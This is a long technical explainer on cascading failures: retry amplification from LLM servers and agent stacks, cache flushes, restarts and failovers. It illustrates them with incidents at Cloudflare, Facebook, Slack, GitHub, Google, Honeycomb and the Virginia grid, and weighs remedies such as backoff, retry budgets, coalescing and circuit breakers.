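An operator who relied on the server's own count of prompt tokens would have underestimated the load. vLLM counts a prompt's tokens only when the model produces its first piece of output, so the count leaves out prompts that vLLM cancels before then. Across the three models, the count left out between a fifth and two thirds of the prompt tokens that the server had accepted.

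Smaller pulses did less harm. After a pulse of 1.5 times capacity, which left 54 seconds of work, all three models recovered even with retries on. After a pulse of twice the capacity, which left 107 seconds, two recovered and Qwen2.5-7B did not. The researchers ran each test only once per model, but the results are consistent with the loop starting when the queue takes about as long to clear as clients will wait.

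If clients wait ten minutes, it would therefore take a much larger backlog to start the loop. The test calls also arrived on schedule whether or not the server had answered earlier ones, so a server used mainly by agents that wait for each answer might recover more easily.

### How agents stack retries

An agent's request often passes through several pieces of software that each retry on their own. Suppose the client library, which sends the request, makes up to three attempts per tool call, the agent's loop calls the tool up to three times, and the job runner, which starts the agent, runs a failed job a second time. If every attempt fails, one query becomes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 requests, and fifty workers with one query each would send 900. Someone reviewing the tool calls for one query would see only six, because the client library's retries happen within each call.

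Common retry defaults make such totals plausible. OpenAI's Python library retries twice, as Zhang and Wang note, and AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the same default for most of its client libraries. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* says its Python library for language models retries up to four times. Strands Agents, an agent framework, makes up to six attempts when a model provider refuses calls for exceeding a rate limit. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, retries brief failures up to ten times.

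Most of these settings apply to calls to the language model, so the extra load falls on the company that runs the model. But an agent that operates a cloud system may send its commands through AWS's libraries, and their retries add load to that system.

Programmers can also stack retries without noticing. Klymenko (2026), in *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks*, points out that wrapping a framework's model call in a general retry library adds a second retry loop around the framework's own. Klymenko also tested two such frameworks against a simulated provider that refused calls and asked clients to wait three seconds. Spring AI waited, but LangChain4j tried again after about half a second. LangChain4j also repeated calls that the provider had completed if the answer arrived in the wrong format.

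Many agents that retry at the same fixed interval will send their requests again at the same time. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, simulates 100 simultaneous requests to a provider that accepts 15 a minute. Even without retries, that provider would need almost seven minutes to accept them all. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a similar case during a failover between model providers, in which refused clients all waited exactly two seconds before retrying. At that interval, 100 clients would send up to 3,000 requests a minute to a provider that can accept only 15.

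The model may also decide to retry after reading that a tool call has timed out. These retries may have no set limit, and the model's choice can depend on small details of wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this with simulated software tasks such as publishing a release. The model couldn't tell from a timeout whether the action had happened, so a retry could perform it twice. It could avoid this by reusing the original request's idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and perform the action only once.

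GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt contained no other key. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it reused the correct key in only 10 trials. In 11 it retried with the invalid key, which could have duplicated the action, and in the rest it left the problem unresolved. Two other GPT-5.6 models made no mistakes in this test. The study measured duplicated actions, not load, but it shows that changing a single line of a model's instructions can change how it retries.

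### Cloudflare's dashboard, September 12, 2025

Cloudflare delivers and protects websites for other companies, which manage their settings through a web dashboard or an API. Both depend on an internal program called the Tenant Service, which helps check whether each request has permission. On September 12, 2025, the service became overloaded, and customers had trouble changing their settings for 75 minutes. The websites Cloudflare serves were not affected, because separate systems handle their traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

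At 16:32 UTC, Cloudflare released a new version of the dashboard with a programming error. The code was meant to call the Tenant Service once when it displayed a page. But one of the values it checked for changes always appeared to be new, so the dashboard made the same call many times, and it also retried failed calls. The service handled this load for almost an hour and a half. Engineers began to install a new version of the Tenant Service at 17:50, and seven minutes later the service was overwhelmed.

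The engineers gave the service more computing power. By 18:17 the API was working for 98% of requests, but the dashboard had not recovered. When they restarted the service, all the open dashboards tried to log back in at once, and the service became unstable again. Engineers call this a thundering herd, and the dashboard's error made it larger.

The service was still returning many errors, and the engineers suspected that the errors were keeping the dashboard down. At 18:58 they installed a patch that removed some of the failing code. The patch made matters worse and disrupted the API a second time. They limited the rate of requests at 19:01 and removed the patch by 19:12, when the dashboard recovered fully.

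Cloudflare calls the dashboard's error the immediate trigger, but the service had run with that error for 85 minutes before it failed, and it recovered before engineers released the correction. The error had used up spare capacity and left the service vulnerable to the update. Some of the extra load came from the faulty code and would have continued even if every call had succeeded, so this was not a pure retry storm.

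Cloudflare's engineers saw the increase in traffic at once but could not easily tell retries from new requests. If they had known that most were new, they would have found the loop in the dashboard sooner. Cloudflare decided to label retries and add random delays between them. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) also distinguishes retries from new requests in its model of the retry loop.

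### What each remedy gives up

The most common remedy is exponential backoff, in which a client waits about twice as long before each new attempt. Engineers usually add jitter, a random change to the delay that keeps clients from returning together. AWS's client libraries calculate the wait before each retry as follows:

delay = random number between 0 and 1 × the smaller of 20 seconds and (base delay × 2^r)

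Here r is 0 for the first retry and 1 for the second. The base delay is 50 milliseconds after a brief fault and one second after the service refuses a request for exceeding a rate limit. If a brief fault causes requests from 1,000 clients to fail at the same moment, their first retries spread over 50 milliseconds.

Backoff makes the user wait longer, and it helps only if the overload ends before the client tries again. With a base delay of 50 milliseconds, two retries add at most 150 milliseconds, which is far too short to outlast an overload of several minutes. Longer delays also don't reduce the number of attempts. In the example with 600 calls a second, clients that make four attempts per call will eventually send 2,400 requests a second, however long they wait between attempts.

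A retry budget caps the share of total traffic that may be retries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that limiting the attempts per request is not enough, because many requests can fail together and each use its full allowance. If retries can add at most 10% to the number of first attempts, amplification cannot exceed 1.1. A service that can complete 1,000 requests a second would then remain stable up to about 909 new requests a second, compared with 250 when every call may make four attempts. This assumes that overload does not reduce the service's capacity and that refusing a retry uses almost none of that capacity.

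AWS builds a similar limit into its client libraries. Each client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for a retry after a brief fault, or 5 after a rate-limit refusal. It gets those tokens back if the retry succeeds, and gains one for each request that succeeds on the first attempt. When the tokens run out, the client stops retrying but still sends new requests. If every request fails with a brief fault, the client can make about 35 retries before it stops retrying.

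AWS made this the default on November 10, 2026, although some libraries may receive it later. Several older libraries, including the one for Python, had used a mode with no standard limit of this kind. AWS says clients in that mode would use all their attempts no matter how many requests were failing.

The tokens usually belong to one client in one running program, so they limit retries less effectively for agents. Fifty workers with separate clients could make about 1,750 retries in total before they all stopped. An agent that starts a new program for every command would get a full set of tokens each time, so the limit might never take effect.

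Budgets also give up on some calls that a retry might have saved. Zhang and Wang measured this by testing a budget of 10% on their overloaded server. They compared it with request coalescing, which attaches a retry to the work already under way for the same call, so that the server does the work only once and the client still gets the answer. Both restored service on all three models, but they delivered different calls. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

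| Control | Calls from the pulse that received an answer | Later calls answered within two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Coalescing | 100% | 83–90% |
| Retry budget, with cancellation | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing, with cancellation after 10 seconds | 100% | 89% |

Later calls are those that arrived at least two minutes after the pulse. The last two rows come from a separate set of runs. The budget blocked more than 90% of retries, which let the server catch up, but it saved few of the calls from the pulse. Coalescing delivered all of them, though nearly half took more than two minutes. Coalescing would be better for an agent that can't continue without an answer, while a budget with cancellation may be better for a service whose users won't wait.

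Coalescing works only while the original request is still running. When the researchers cancelled requests as soon as clients disconnected, the retries had no running request to join and the service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this, because clients retried within three seconds. Coalescing also needs a label shared by all attempts at the same call, and OpenAI's Python library did not send one by default. If several machines receive the requests, they have to share a record of which calls are in progress.

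A circuit breaker stops sending requests to a service that is failing too often, waits, and then tries again. In Mehan and Saluja's simulation, it stopped requests for 30 seconds when half of them failed. This almost eliminated amplification and kept the success rate within about two percentage points of the rate without retries. A more elaborate retry budget, which shrinks as failures increase, did about as well. Neither did better than making no retries, so in these overloads the benefit came from stopping the retries.

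A circuit breaker stops retries, but it also blocks new requests, including some that would have succeeded. It can switch repeatedly between letting all traffic through and stopping it, so the load swings up and down.

Tavori and colleagues' system, RetryGuard, turns off retries but still lets new requests through. It monitors how many requests a service rejects. In one test, it turned retries off when more than 20% of requests failed for 30 seconds, then restored them gradually once the failure rate had fallen.

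The first test of RetryGuard, on AWS, used a program that could scale up almost instantly and a database that took much longer. With the older default settings in AWS's Python library, clients made 2.09 retries per request, and 19.8% of requests failed. With RetryGuard, they made 0.05, and 18.8% failed. The extra retries didn't reduce failures, but they raised the bill about tenfold because AWS charged for the time the program spent waiting. In a second test, on a group of small services, RetryGuard reduced the peak number of running copies from 616 to 209.

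RetryGuard needs time to distinguish a lasting overload from a brief fault. When Tavori and colleagues shortened that time, RetryGuard prevented more than 90% of unnecessary retries under a light overload. But it also turned retries off when the service was healthy, and the share of requests that failed under normal load rose from 1.0% to 5.3%. RetryGuard removes only the load that retries add. When new requests alone exceed capacity, operators have to add capacity or refuse some requests.

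## Cache flushes and restarts: losing the stored results that protect a database

A service that loses the stored results it needs to keep up with its users can stay overloaded even if no client repeats a request. Operators sometimes flush (empty) a cache because it holds out-of-date results. An agent managing a web shop might do the same because customers are seeing yesterday's prices. The database still holds every record, and the service can rebuild the cached copies from it, so a check that tests only for data loss would allow the flush. But until the copies are rebuilt, the database has to handle the requests that the cache used to answer.

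### How an empty cache overloads a database

With a look-aside cache, a popular arrangement, the application looks for a record in the cache first. If the record is there (a hit), the application answers the user at once. If it isn't (a miss), the application reads the record from the database, answers the user, and puts a copy in the cache for next time. The hit rate is the share of requests that the cache answers, and the miss rate is the rest.

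In the example from Huang and colleagues, a cache with a hit rate of 90% lets a database that can answer 300 requests a second support 3,000. After a flush, all 3,000 reach the database. It can catch up only when

load × miss rate < database capacity

| Hit rate | Requests reaching the database at a load of 3,000 a second | Load at which the database is full |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 a second | 300 a second |
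| 50% | 1,500 a second | 600 a second |
| 80% | 600 a second | 1,500 a second |
| 90% | 300 a second | 3,000 a second |
| 95% | 150 a second | 6,000 a second |

At a hit rate of 80%, the cache still answers most requests, but the database receives twice as many as it can handle. Even at 90%, the database has no spare capacity, so a careful operator would keep the load well below 3,000.

Many caches hold their entries in memory, so restarting a cache server also empties it. If ten servers share the cache equally, restarting one lowers the hit rate from 90% to 81% and sends 570 requests a second to the database. In Luu and Yue's article on failures of Twitter's caches, Yue recalls that in her first six months at the company, every restart of a single cache server caused what Twitter would later class as a top-severity incident. On a good day, a restart might cause about 5% of outside requests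 to the site to fail.

The more requests a cache answers, the more the load on the database grows when the cache is lost. Amazon's database service DynamoDB once cached routing information, which records where each part of a table is stored. The hit rate was about 99.75%, according to a paper by its engineers, quoted in jmason.ie's *Links for 2022-07-14* (2022). Only about one request in 400 needed a lookup beyond the cache, so starting with empty caches would multiply those lookups by about 400.

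### Why the cache may not refill

Suppose the application waits one second for the database to answer. Just after a flush, 3,000 reads arrive every second and the database completes 300, so the queue grows by 2,700 a second. After a ninth of a second, the queue holds 300 reads, which is one second of work. Reads that join behind them will time out, and the application will put nothing in the cache for them.

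Only about the first 333 reads return in time. Many will be for the same few popular records, so they may add far fewer than 333 entries to the cache. If the cache can then serve more than 90% of later requests from those entries, the queue shrinks and the service recovers. Otherwise the queue keeps growing, and the database runs at full capacity producing results that never reach the cache. The load on the service stays at 3,000 requests a second, with no retries.

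In its model, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* finds that the cache recovers only if it is full enough before the first database read times out. The database takes requests in order, so once one read has timed out, every later one waits even longer and times out too. Huang and colleagues make a weaker claim, since a cache should eventually recover if even a few reads succeed. They counted a test as a metastable failure if the service had not recovered after an hour.

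Their test service had a database of 34.6 million entries and a one-gigabyte cache. They deleted the most popular entries from the cache and watched whether the hit rate recovered. At low load, the service recovered even from losing the whole cache. As the load rose, smaller losses were enough to prevent recovery. Popular entries are the easiest to restore because users soon request them again, so losing less popular ones could do more lasting harm.

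The service also withstood larger losses when it waited two seconds for the database instead of one. In the example above, the longer wait would let about 667 reads return in time.

At the same load, a service with a cache hit rate of about 95% withstood larger cache losses than one with a rate of 80%. A high hit rate usually means that most requests are for a few records, which the cache regains quickly. But it can lead operators to take on more load, which removes the advantage.

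### Facebook, September 23, 2010

Facebook had an automatic system that checked configuration values, the settings its programs read as they run. If a program found an invalid value in the cache, it fetched a new copy from a group of databases. This worked when only the cached copy was wrong. On September 23, 2010, engineers changed the stored original to a value the programs treated as invalid, so every program tried to fetch a replacement at once. Hundreds of thousands of queries a second overwhelmed the databases (Facebook, 2010).

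The programs also treated a database error as an invalid value and deleted the cached entry, so each failed query led to more queries. Engineers corrected the original value, but the flood of queries continued because the databases were still returning errors.

To stop it, the engineers cut off all traffic to the databases, which meant turning off the site. They let users back slowly once the databases had recovered. The outage lasted about two and a half hours and was Facebook's worst in more than four years. The company then switched off the system that corrected the values.

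At Facebook, failed reads removed entries from the cache, whereas in an ordinary look-aside cache they only leave missing entries unfilled. Even entries that had survived the first surge could therefore disappear.

### Slack, February 22, 2022

*Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, 2022) describes how a software upgrade at the messaging company Slack gradually emptied the cache. Engineers were upgrading Consul, a program that runs on every server and lists it in a shared directory. They upgraded a quarter of the servers at a time and restarted Consul on them one after another to avoid simultaneous restarts. Two such steps had gone smoothly the week before.

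When Consul restarted on a cache server, that server briefly left the directory, and another program, Mcrib, replaced it with an empty spare. If the original server later returned to use, Mcrib emptied it first so that it would not serve old data. As the restarts continued into the day's busiest period, the cache hit rate fell.

One query made the loss much worse. When users open Slack, it loads the members of their group conversations. Slack had divided this data among many databases by user, so finding one conversation's members meant querying all of the databases. The cache normally made this unnecessary, but if even one of a user's conversations was missing from it, the application queried every database. If a user has 20 group conversations and each has a 10% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Most of these queries began to time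 out, so the application could not refill the cache.

The engineers paused the upgrade early, before they suspected it, but this did not help. They then limited how many users could open Slack. People who already had it open got nearly normal service, while most others could not connect. The lower load let some queries finish and refill the cache. The engineers first raised the limit too far and overloaded the databases again, so they lowered it and then raised it in smaller steps. They also rewrote the query to fetch only the conversations missing from the cache, and let it read from additional copies of the databases.

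Mcrib worked as its designers intended. It replaced missing servers faster than the previous system had, which increased the number of empty caches. Nolan warns that a short network fault could have had the same effect, or possibly a worse one, because it would affect many cache servers at once.

The upgrade step that led to the outage was the same kind of step that had already succeeded twice. A reviewer who judged it by the command or by those earlier results would have had good reason to approve it.

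### Entries that expire together

A cache can also lose its contents on a timer, because applications usually give each entry an expiry time so that users don't see old data for too long. On Saturday, February 7, 2026, GitHub was about to offer a new AI model and wanted it to reach customers quickly, so it shortened the refresh time of a cache of user settings from 12 hours to two, which can mean six times as many refreshes. New versions of two popular applications that used GitHub's servers had also just been released. They sent more than ten times as much read traffic as before, and the traffic grew as people installed them (GitHub).

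On February 9, a configuration change to the same cache made the system rewrite many entries at once. Two incidents followed, degrading service for a total of 2 hours and 43 minutes, according to GitHub's report for that month.

In March, engineers released a change meant to reduce the load from these writes. A bug in it made every user's entry expire, so the system had to recalculate and rewrite them all. At the peak, about 40% of requests to github.com failed (GitHub). In these incidents, both reading the data and writing new entries added to the load.

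### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

Restarting an ordinary application can have an effect similar to a flush, because the program has to reload whatever it had kept in memory. Google's report on its outage of June 12, 2025, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints, gives an example. In Google's cloud, a program called Service Control checks whether each request has permission and is within the customer's quota. It runs separately in each region and reads the rules from a database table there.

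At about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the tables and spread around the world within seconds. Google had added faulty code to Service Control two weeks earlier, and the blank fields made the service crash repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within 40 minutes they had switched off the faulty code everywhere, and smaller regions began to recover.

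In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the table they all had to read. The copies did not wait for randomised, increasing intervals before retrying. Google slowed the restarts and sent some of the reads to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1, one of its largest regions, took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products that depended on Service Control took longer, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* puts the whole disruption at about seven hours.

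Google has since said it would check that its systems use randomised backoff. A smaller test might not have exposed the problem, because the smaller regions restarted the same program without overloading their tables.

### What else a restart throws away

Restarting a program is a standard first repair, and an agent with the right permissions can choose it too. A restart can end an overload by clearing the queues, as it did at Twitter. But it also discards the program's warm state, which builds up as the program runs, makes it faster and reduces its load on other systems.

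Programs keep database connections open for reuse because setting up a new one takes work on both sides. *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (Soo, 2019) describes an outage at Honeycomb, a company that makes monitoring software, in which its servers opened about ten thousand new connections to a database that was already struggling. Each new connection also ran a short query. Restarting all the servers at once would create a similar surge.

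Programs also store the network addresses of other services. After a restart they have to look these up again, and if many programs do so at once, they can overload the lookup system. In OpenAI's 2024 outage, the stored addresses expired and the new lookups added to the load on the control plane.

Some programming languages, including Java, translate frequently used code into faster machine code while the program runs. A restarted program loses this compiled code and is slower until it has been running for some time. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and together receive 700. Restarting one takes it offline for a minute, after which it works at half speed for five minutes. An agent restarts the next server as soon as the last one responds. From the sixth restart, one server is offline, five are slow and four are at full speed:

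capacity = (5 × 50) + (4 × 100) = 650 requests a second

The service is now overloaded. Capacity stayed at or above 750 during the first four restarts, so the agent would have seen each server return with no sign of lasting trouble. If it had waited for each server to warm up, capacity would have stayed at or above 900, but the job would have taken an hour instead of ten minutes.

### Removing the loop

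According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, the feedback between a cache and its database is unusual because a designer can remove it, which is impossible for a retry loop. To remove it, the web server randomly selects some of its database reads and never times them out. The server caches these answers however late they arrive, so the cache keeps filling.

In the example with 3,000 requests a second, suppose the server chooses one read in ten. The database then adds as many as 30 useful answers to the cache every second, instead of none. The chosen reads must include records that many users want, which random selection makes likely. Users don't have to wait for a late answer, because the application can report an error and still store the result when it arrives.

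The refill may be slow, though. If the hit rate has not improved after a minute, the queue holds 162,000 reads, or nine minutes of work. The server must also keep the chosen reads open for all that time. The paper's model leaves out the removal of old entries to make room for new ones, so a small cache that constantly replaces its contents may recover less well.

The paper also discusses two changes that make the loop less likely without removing it. A longer timeout gives the cache more time to fill, but users wait longer for requests that fail, and the application takes longer to notice a real fault. The database could also answer the newest reads first. In the example, it could then answer 300 of the 3,000 reads arriving each second before the application times out, and all 300 results would go into the cache. The other 2,700 reads would fail, and the oldest might never get an answer.

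Honeycomb's database software took waiting queries in random order, so a query could wait almost any length of time. Soo favours having Honeycomb take the newest queries first, or refuse new ones when all connections are in use. Soo would rather have 90% of requests succeed quickly and 10% fail than have nearly all of them time out.

### Refilling gradually

An operator who needs to flush a cache can clear part of it, wait for that part to refill, and then clear more. Suppose the service from the example receives 2,400 requests a second, and 240 of them reach the database, which can handle another 60. Clearing a random 2% of the entries adds about 43 requests a second, which the database can handle. Clearing 5% adds 108 and overloads it. With a minute between steps, clearing the whole cache 2% at a time takes about 50 minutes, and some customers will see the old prices until the end. If the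 job might run into the busiest hour, the steps must also be small enough for the load then.

Once the cache is empty, operators can still control the load on the service. The last column of the first table gives the upper limits, such as fewer than 300 requests a second at the start and fewer than 600 when the hit rate reaches 50%. Facebook and Slack both recovered by letting users back slowly, which meant turning away users whom the service could normally have handled. Google Cloud (2026) also returned traffic gradually to a London data centre that had lost power on October 20, 2026.

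Operators can load the cache themselves before users ask for the data. After a later database failure, Honeycomb forced its system to reload the records of every customer dataset used in the previous day. Engineers did this by resetting the time each dataset had last received data to the current time. The cache refilled, but parts of the product then showed users the wrong time for their latest data.

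### One refill per entry, and answering with old results

When a popular entry disappears from the cache, every request for it goes to the database until the first answer comes back. If users request it 1,000 times a second, the database receives about 100 identical queries when each takes 100 milliseconds, and about 1,000 when each takes a second. An application can avoid this by sending one query and making the other requests wait for its result, as request coalescing does for retries.

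Honeycomb lacked this protection in its 2019 outage. Its servers cached the internal number of each customer dataset for 60 seconds. After an entry expired, every request for that dataset queried the database until a new copy arrived. The outage began with a stall of about 1.5 seconds, probably caused by a routine command that closes and reopens the database's logs. Queries piled up and slowed the cache refills, which let more queries through to the database.

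A second fault emptied the cache again. When a server found an expired entry, it started a separate task to delete that entry. The task normally finished before the new copy arrived, but on the overloaded servers it ran late and deleted the new copy, in one case less than a second after the server had stored it. The servers ended up rejecting most incoming traffic.

Limiting each entry to one refill has drawbacks. All the waiting requests depend on a single query, so they all wait if it is slow and may all fail if it fails. If 500 servers each apply the limit separately, they can still send 500 identical queries unless they coordinate. The limit also does little to reduce the database's load when users want many different records, because each record needs its own query.

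Alternatively, the application can keep answering with an expired entry while one query fetches a new copy, so users do not have to wait for the refresh. Honeycomb's cache software already had this feature, but the code for looking up datasets did not use it. Soo concludes that using it would have avoided all the extra queries.

This works only if the old entry still exists, so an operator would have to mark entries as expired instead of deleting them. Users may also get out-of-date answers until the database recovers. Slack could accept that for group conversations because their membership never changes. Serving old entries would be a poor choice for permissions, since an old copy could let in someone whose access an administrator has just withdrawn.

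## Cascading failovers: moving traffic from failing servers to healthy ones

A server that has just lost its cache is slow, but it still works. Automatic systems often treat such a server as broken and send its users to other servers. An agent that sees errors from one data centre may do the same, because moving traffic is a standard repair and deletes nothing. If the other servers have too little spare capacity, the extra traffic can overload them and turn a local fault into a general outage.

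### How traffic moves between servers

Every few seconds, a load balancer sends each server a health check, usually a small request that a working server can answer easily. If a server returns an error or takes too long, the load balancer stops sending it users' requests and divides them among the other servers. Moving work from a component that seems to have failed to another one is called a failover.

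Databases fail over too. A database often has one primary copy, which accepts all changes, and several replicas, which copy them. If the primary fails, nobody can save anything until a replica takes its place. According to GitHub (2018), such an outage lasts as long as it takes to detect the failure, promote a replica and announce the new primary to other programs. Automation shortens all three steps.

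A health check can test whether a program is running or whether it can handle a certain kind of request right now. Google advises using the first test to decide on restarts and the second to direct traffic, because otherwise a program may be restarted just for being busy. Health checks can also cause delays themselves. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in a gateway, a program that passes requests to several language-model providers. The gateway's health check ran a database query that held up every other request until it finished.

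### The arithmetic of spare capacity

Cloud companies divide a region into zones, which are data centres that should not fail together. If several equal zones share the load evenly and some of them fail, the load on each survivor is:

new utilisation = old utilisation × number of zones ÷ number of surviving zones

With three zones at 70%, losing one leaves the other two at 105%. At 60%, it leaves them at 90%. The highest utilisation at which the survivors can still carry the whole load depends on the number of zones:

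| Zones | Limit if one fails | Limit if two fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | none survive |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 6 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

A 5% overload takes time to become noticeable. If each zone can complete 1,000 requests a second, a surviving zone at 105% load receives 1,050, so its queue grows by 50 requests a second. After a minute, a new request waits three seconds. Someone who checked the failover after twenty seconds would probably conclude that it had worked.

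If one of three zones running at 60% of capacity fails and its traffic is split evenly, the two survivors run at 90%. They can keep up, but they respond more slowly. Their spare capacity has fallen from 40% to 10%, so the simple queueing formula gives a mean delay four times as long. If the load balancer instead sends all the failed zone's traffic to the nearest survivor, that zone's load rises to 120% while the other's stays at 60%.

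Google plans for the loss of two clusters. In its example, each cluster breaks at 5,000 requests a second and the service receives 19,000 at its peak. Four clusters could carry that load, so Google would run six. At peak, each cluster would run at about 63% of its breaking point with all six working, and at 95% with two missing.

An overloaded cluster can fail to complete even the number of requests it normally handles. In Google's example, a cluster that can handle 1,000 requests a second receives 1,200 after another cluster fails. Its servers crash or answer too late, so it completes far fewer than 1,000. The load balancer then sends its requests to other clusters and may overload them too, sometimes within a couple of minutes.

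### When a slow server counts as a dead one

Suppose ten servers can each complete 100 requests a second and together receive 920. A fault slows one to 60 a second. The load balancer still sends it 92, so its queue grows, and about a tenth of users get slow answers or none. The health checks wait in the same queue, so they soon time out and the load balancer removes the server.

The other nine now receive about 102 requests a second each, which is more than they can handle. Their queues grow until another server fails its health check, and the remaining eight receive 115 each. The fault now affects every user, although nine of the ten servers were healthy at the start. Before the load balancer removed the slow server, the ten could still complete 960 requests a second in total, so the service would have kept up if the load balancer had given the slow server less work.

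This kind of cascade is hard to stop once servers start to crash. Google gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because only a few servers are working at any moment. If only a tenth of the servers are working, operators have to cut the load to about 1,000. Google suggests temporarily turning off health checks if they keep causing servers that are only busy to restart.

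As a last resort, some load balancers send requests to all servers if every one of them fails its health check, as AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups* explains. This avoids turning every user away, but it takes effect only after the last server has failed its check.

GitHub's main database went through a similar cycle on September 10, 2012. Engineers were changing its structure, which caused more load than earlier changes of this kind had, and the primary server failed its health check. According to GitHub (2012), the failover software promoted another server and stopped the database on the first one. The new primary had an empty cache, so it performed poorly under the same load and failed its check too. The software then moved the role back to the original server. An engineer ended the cycle by turning off all health checks, and the site recovered as the cache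 filled.

With automatic management off, a standby server did not start copying from the correct primary, and its data fell out of date. When engineers tried to turn the management back on the next morning, the software crashed and the servers split into two groups with conflicting states. The outdated server became primary for seven minutes, and people without permission could access 16 private code repositories. GitHub concluded that anyone on its operations team would have refused these failovers if asked. It changed the settings so that only a person could move the primary role.

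Matsunobu (2012), who created a database failover tool, commented on this outage in *Automating master failover is possible but needs care*. Matsunobu advises against treating too many database connections as a reason to start a failover, and against repeating a failover. Failover replaces an overloaded primary with a slower one that has a cold cache, and the new primary then fails under the same load. Health checks also alternated between passing and failing during AWS's October 2025 outage.

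A failing system can also look healthy. Google's *Managing Load* describes an imaginary shop with three equal regions. One reaches its processor limit slightly before the others and starts refusing requests. Refusals take little processor time, so the load balancer calculates that this region uses less processor time per request and sends it more requests. The region ends up receiving 400 requests a second and refusing most of them, while the other two receive 40 each. Google's remedy is to count each error as more than 100% processor use.

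On October 29, 2025, faulty settings for Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs traffic to customers' websites, spread around the world. They passed every health check because the servers crashed only later, during a clean-up task (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, *Azure Front Door*, 2025). Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025), which relays Microsoft's updates, says that traffic returned gradually to avoid overloading the recovering system.

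### GitHub, October 21, 2018

A database failover can leave two versions of the data. Replicas usually copy changes with a short delay, so a primary that becomes unreachable may hold changes that no replica has. Once a replica takes over and users save new work there, each copy has records that the other lacks.

The new primary may also be farther away. Suppose a page makes 30 database calls one after another. At one millisecond per round trip, the page spends 30 milliseconds on the network. If the new primary is across a continent and each round trip takes 60 milliseconds, that rises to 1.8 seconds.

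GitHub had both problems in 2018, when it was again using automatic failover for its databases, with a program called Orchestrator. At 22:52 UTC on October 21, engineers replacing optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's network hub on the US East Coast and its main data centre there. They restored it in 43 seconds, but a failover had already begun, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

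Orchestrator ran in several places, and a majority of its copies could act without the rest. The copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could reach each other but not the main data centre. They formed a majority, so they started making West Coast databases the primaries. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately began saving users' changes on the West Coast.

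The East Coast databases still held several seconds of changes that had not reached the West Coast. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 such changes. These prevented the East Coast databases from copying new changes from the West Coast. By the time engineers were planning a return, the West Coast databases had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes. Switching straight back would have put those changes at risk, so the engineers kept the West Coast data and rebuilt the East Coast databases to match.

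The applications were still on the East Coast and could not cope with sending most of their database calls across the country. The engineers accepted that the site would be unusable for many users. They also paused two features, including webhooks, which notify other companies' programs of changes on GitHub.

They then restored several terabytes of data from remote backups, which took hours. GitHub tested this procedure every day but had never needed it to rebuild an entire group of databases. All the primaries were back on the East Coast at 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of replicas were hours behind, so users could see old data.

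The engineers had assumed steady progress when they estimated how long the replicas would take to catch up. But by 13:15 the replicas were falling further behind, because people in Europe and the United States were starting work and saving new changes. Extra replicas handled some of the reads, which let the others catch up by 16:24. More than five million webhook events were still waiting, and about 200,000 notifications expired before GitHub sent them.

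Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the loss of connection. GitHub found that Orchestrator had done what its settings allowed, and decided to stop it from promoting databases in another region. Requiring a one-minute wait before any failover would also have prevented this outage, but users would then have been unable to save changes for at least a minute whenever a primary really crashed.

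### Virginia, July 10, 2024

Data centres also fail over their electricity supply. If the grid voltage drops, batteries take over immediately, and generators can follow. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, investigated a case in which many data centres switched to backup power at the same time.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line against lightning failed and caused a permanent fault. The line's automatic equipment tried to reconnect it three times from each end. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, this produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the equipment cleared each fault correctly.

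Data centres took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid, and the utility had disconnected none of it. Many battery systems return a site to the grid soon after a voltage dip ends, but some data centres also count dips. Typically, after three within a minute, they stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and around 1,260 megawatts then left the grid and stayed off for hours.

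When demand suddenly falls, power stations produce more than the grid needs, so frequency and voltage rise. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz instead of the normal 60 and took about four minutes to settle. Operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage, but neither frequency nor voltage reached a risky level. NERC warns that data centres could cause trouble in a future event if they reconnect to the grid in an uncontrolled way.

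Switching to backup power is a sensible precaution for a single data centre. When a 50-megawatt site leaves a grid carrying 100,000 megawatts, demand falls by 0.05% and operators hardly notice. When thirty such sites leave together, demand falls by 1,500 megawatts. The data centres acted together without needing to communicate, because the same dips reached them all and many followed similar rules. The dips they counted came from the line's attempts to reconnect, which were also a protective measure.

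A larger event two years later also cascaded. On July 22, 2026, after another line failed in Northern Virginia, data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The voltage rose when they left the grid, and another 1,099 megawatts of demand disconnected in response, according to PJM, which runs the grid there. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss PJM had seen, though it reported no significant effect on reliability.

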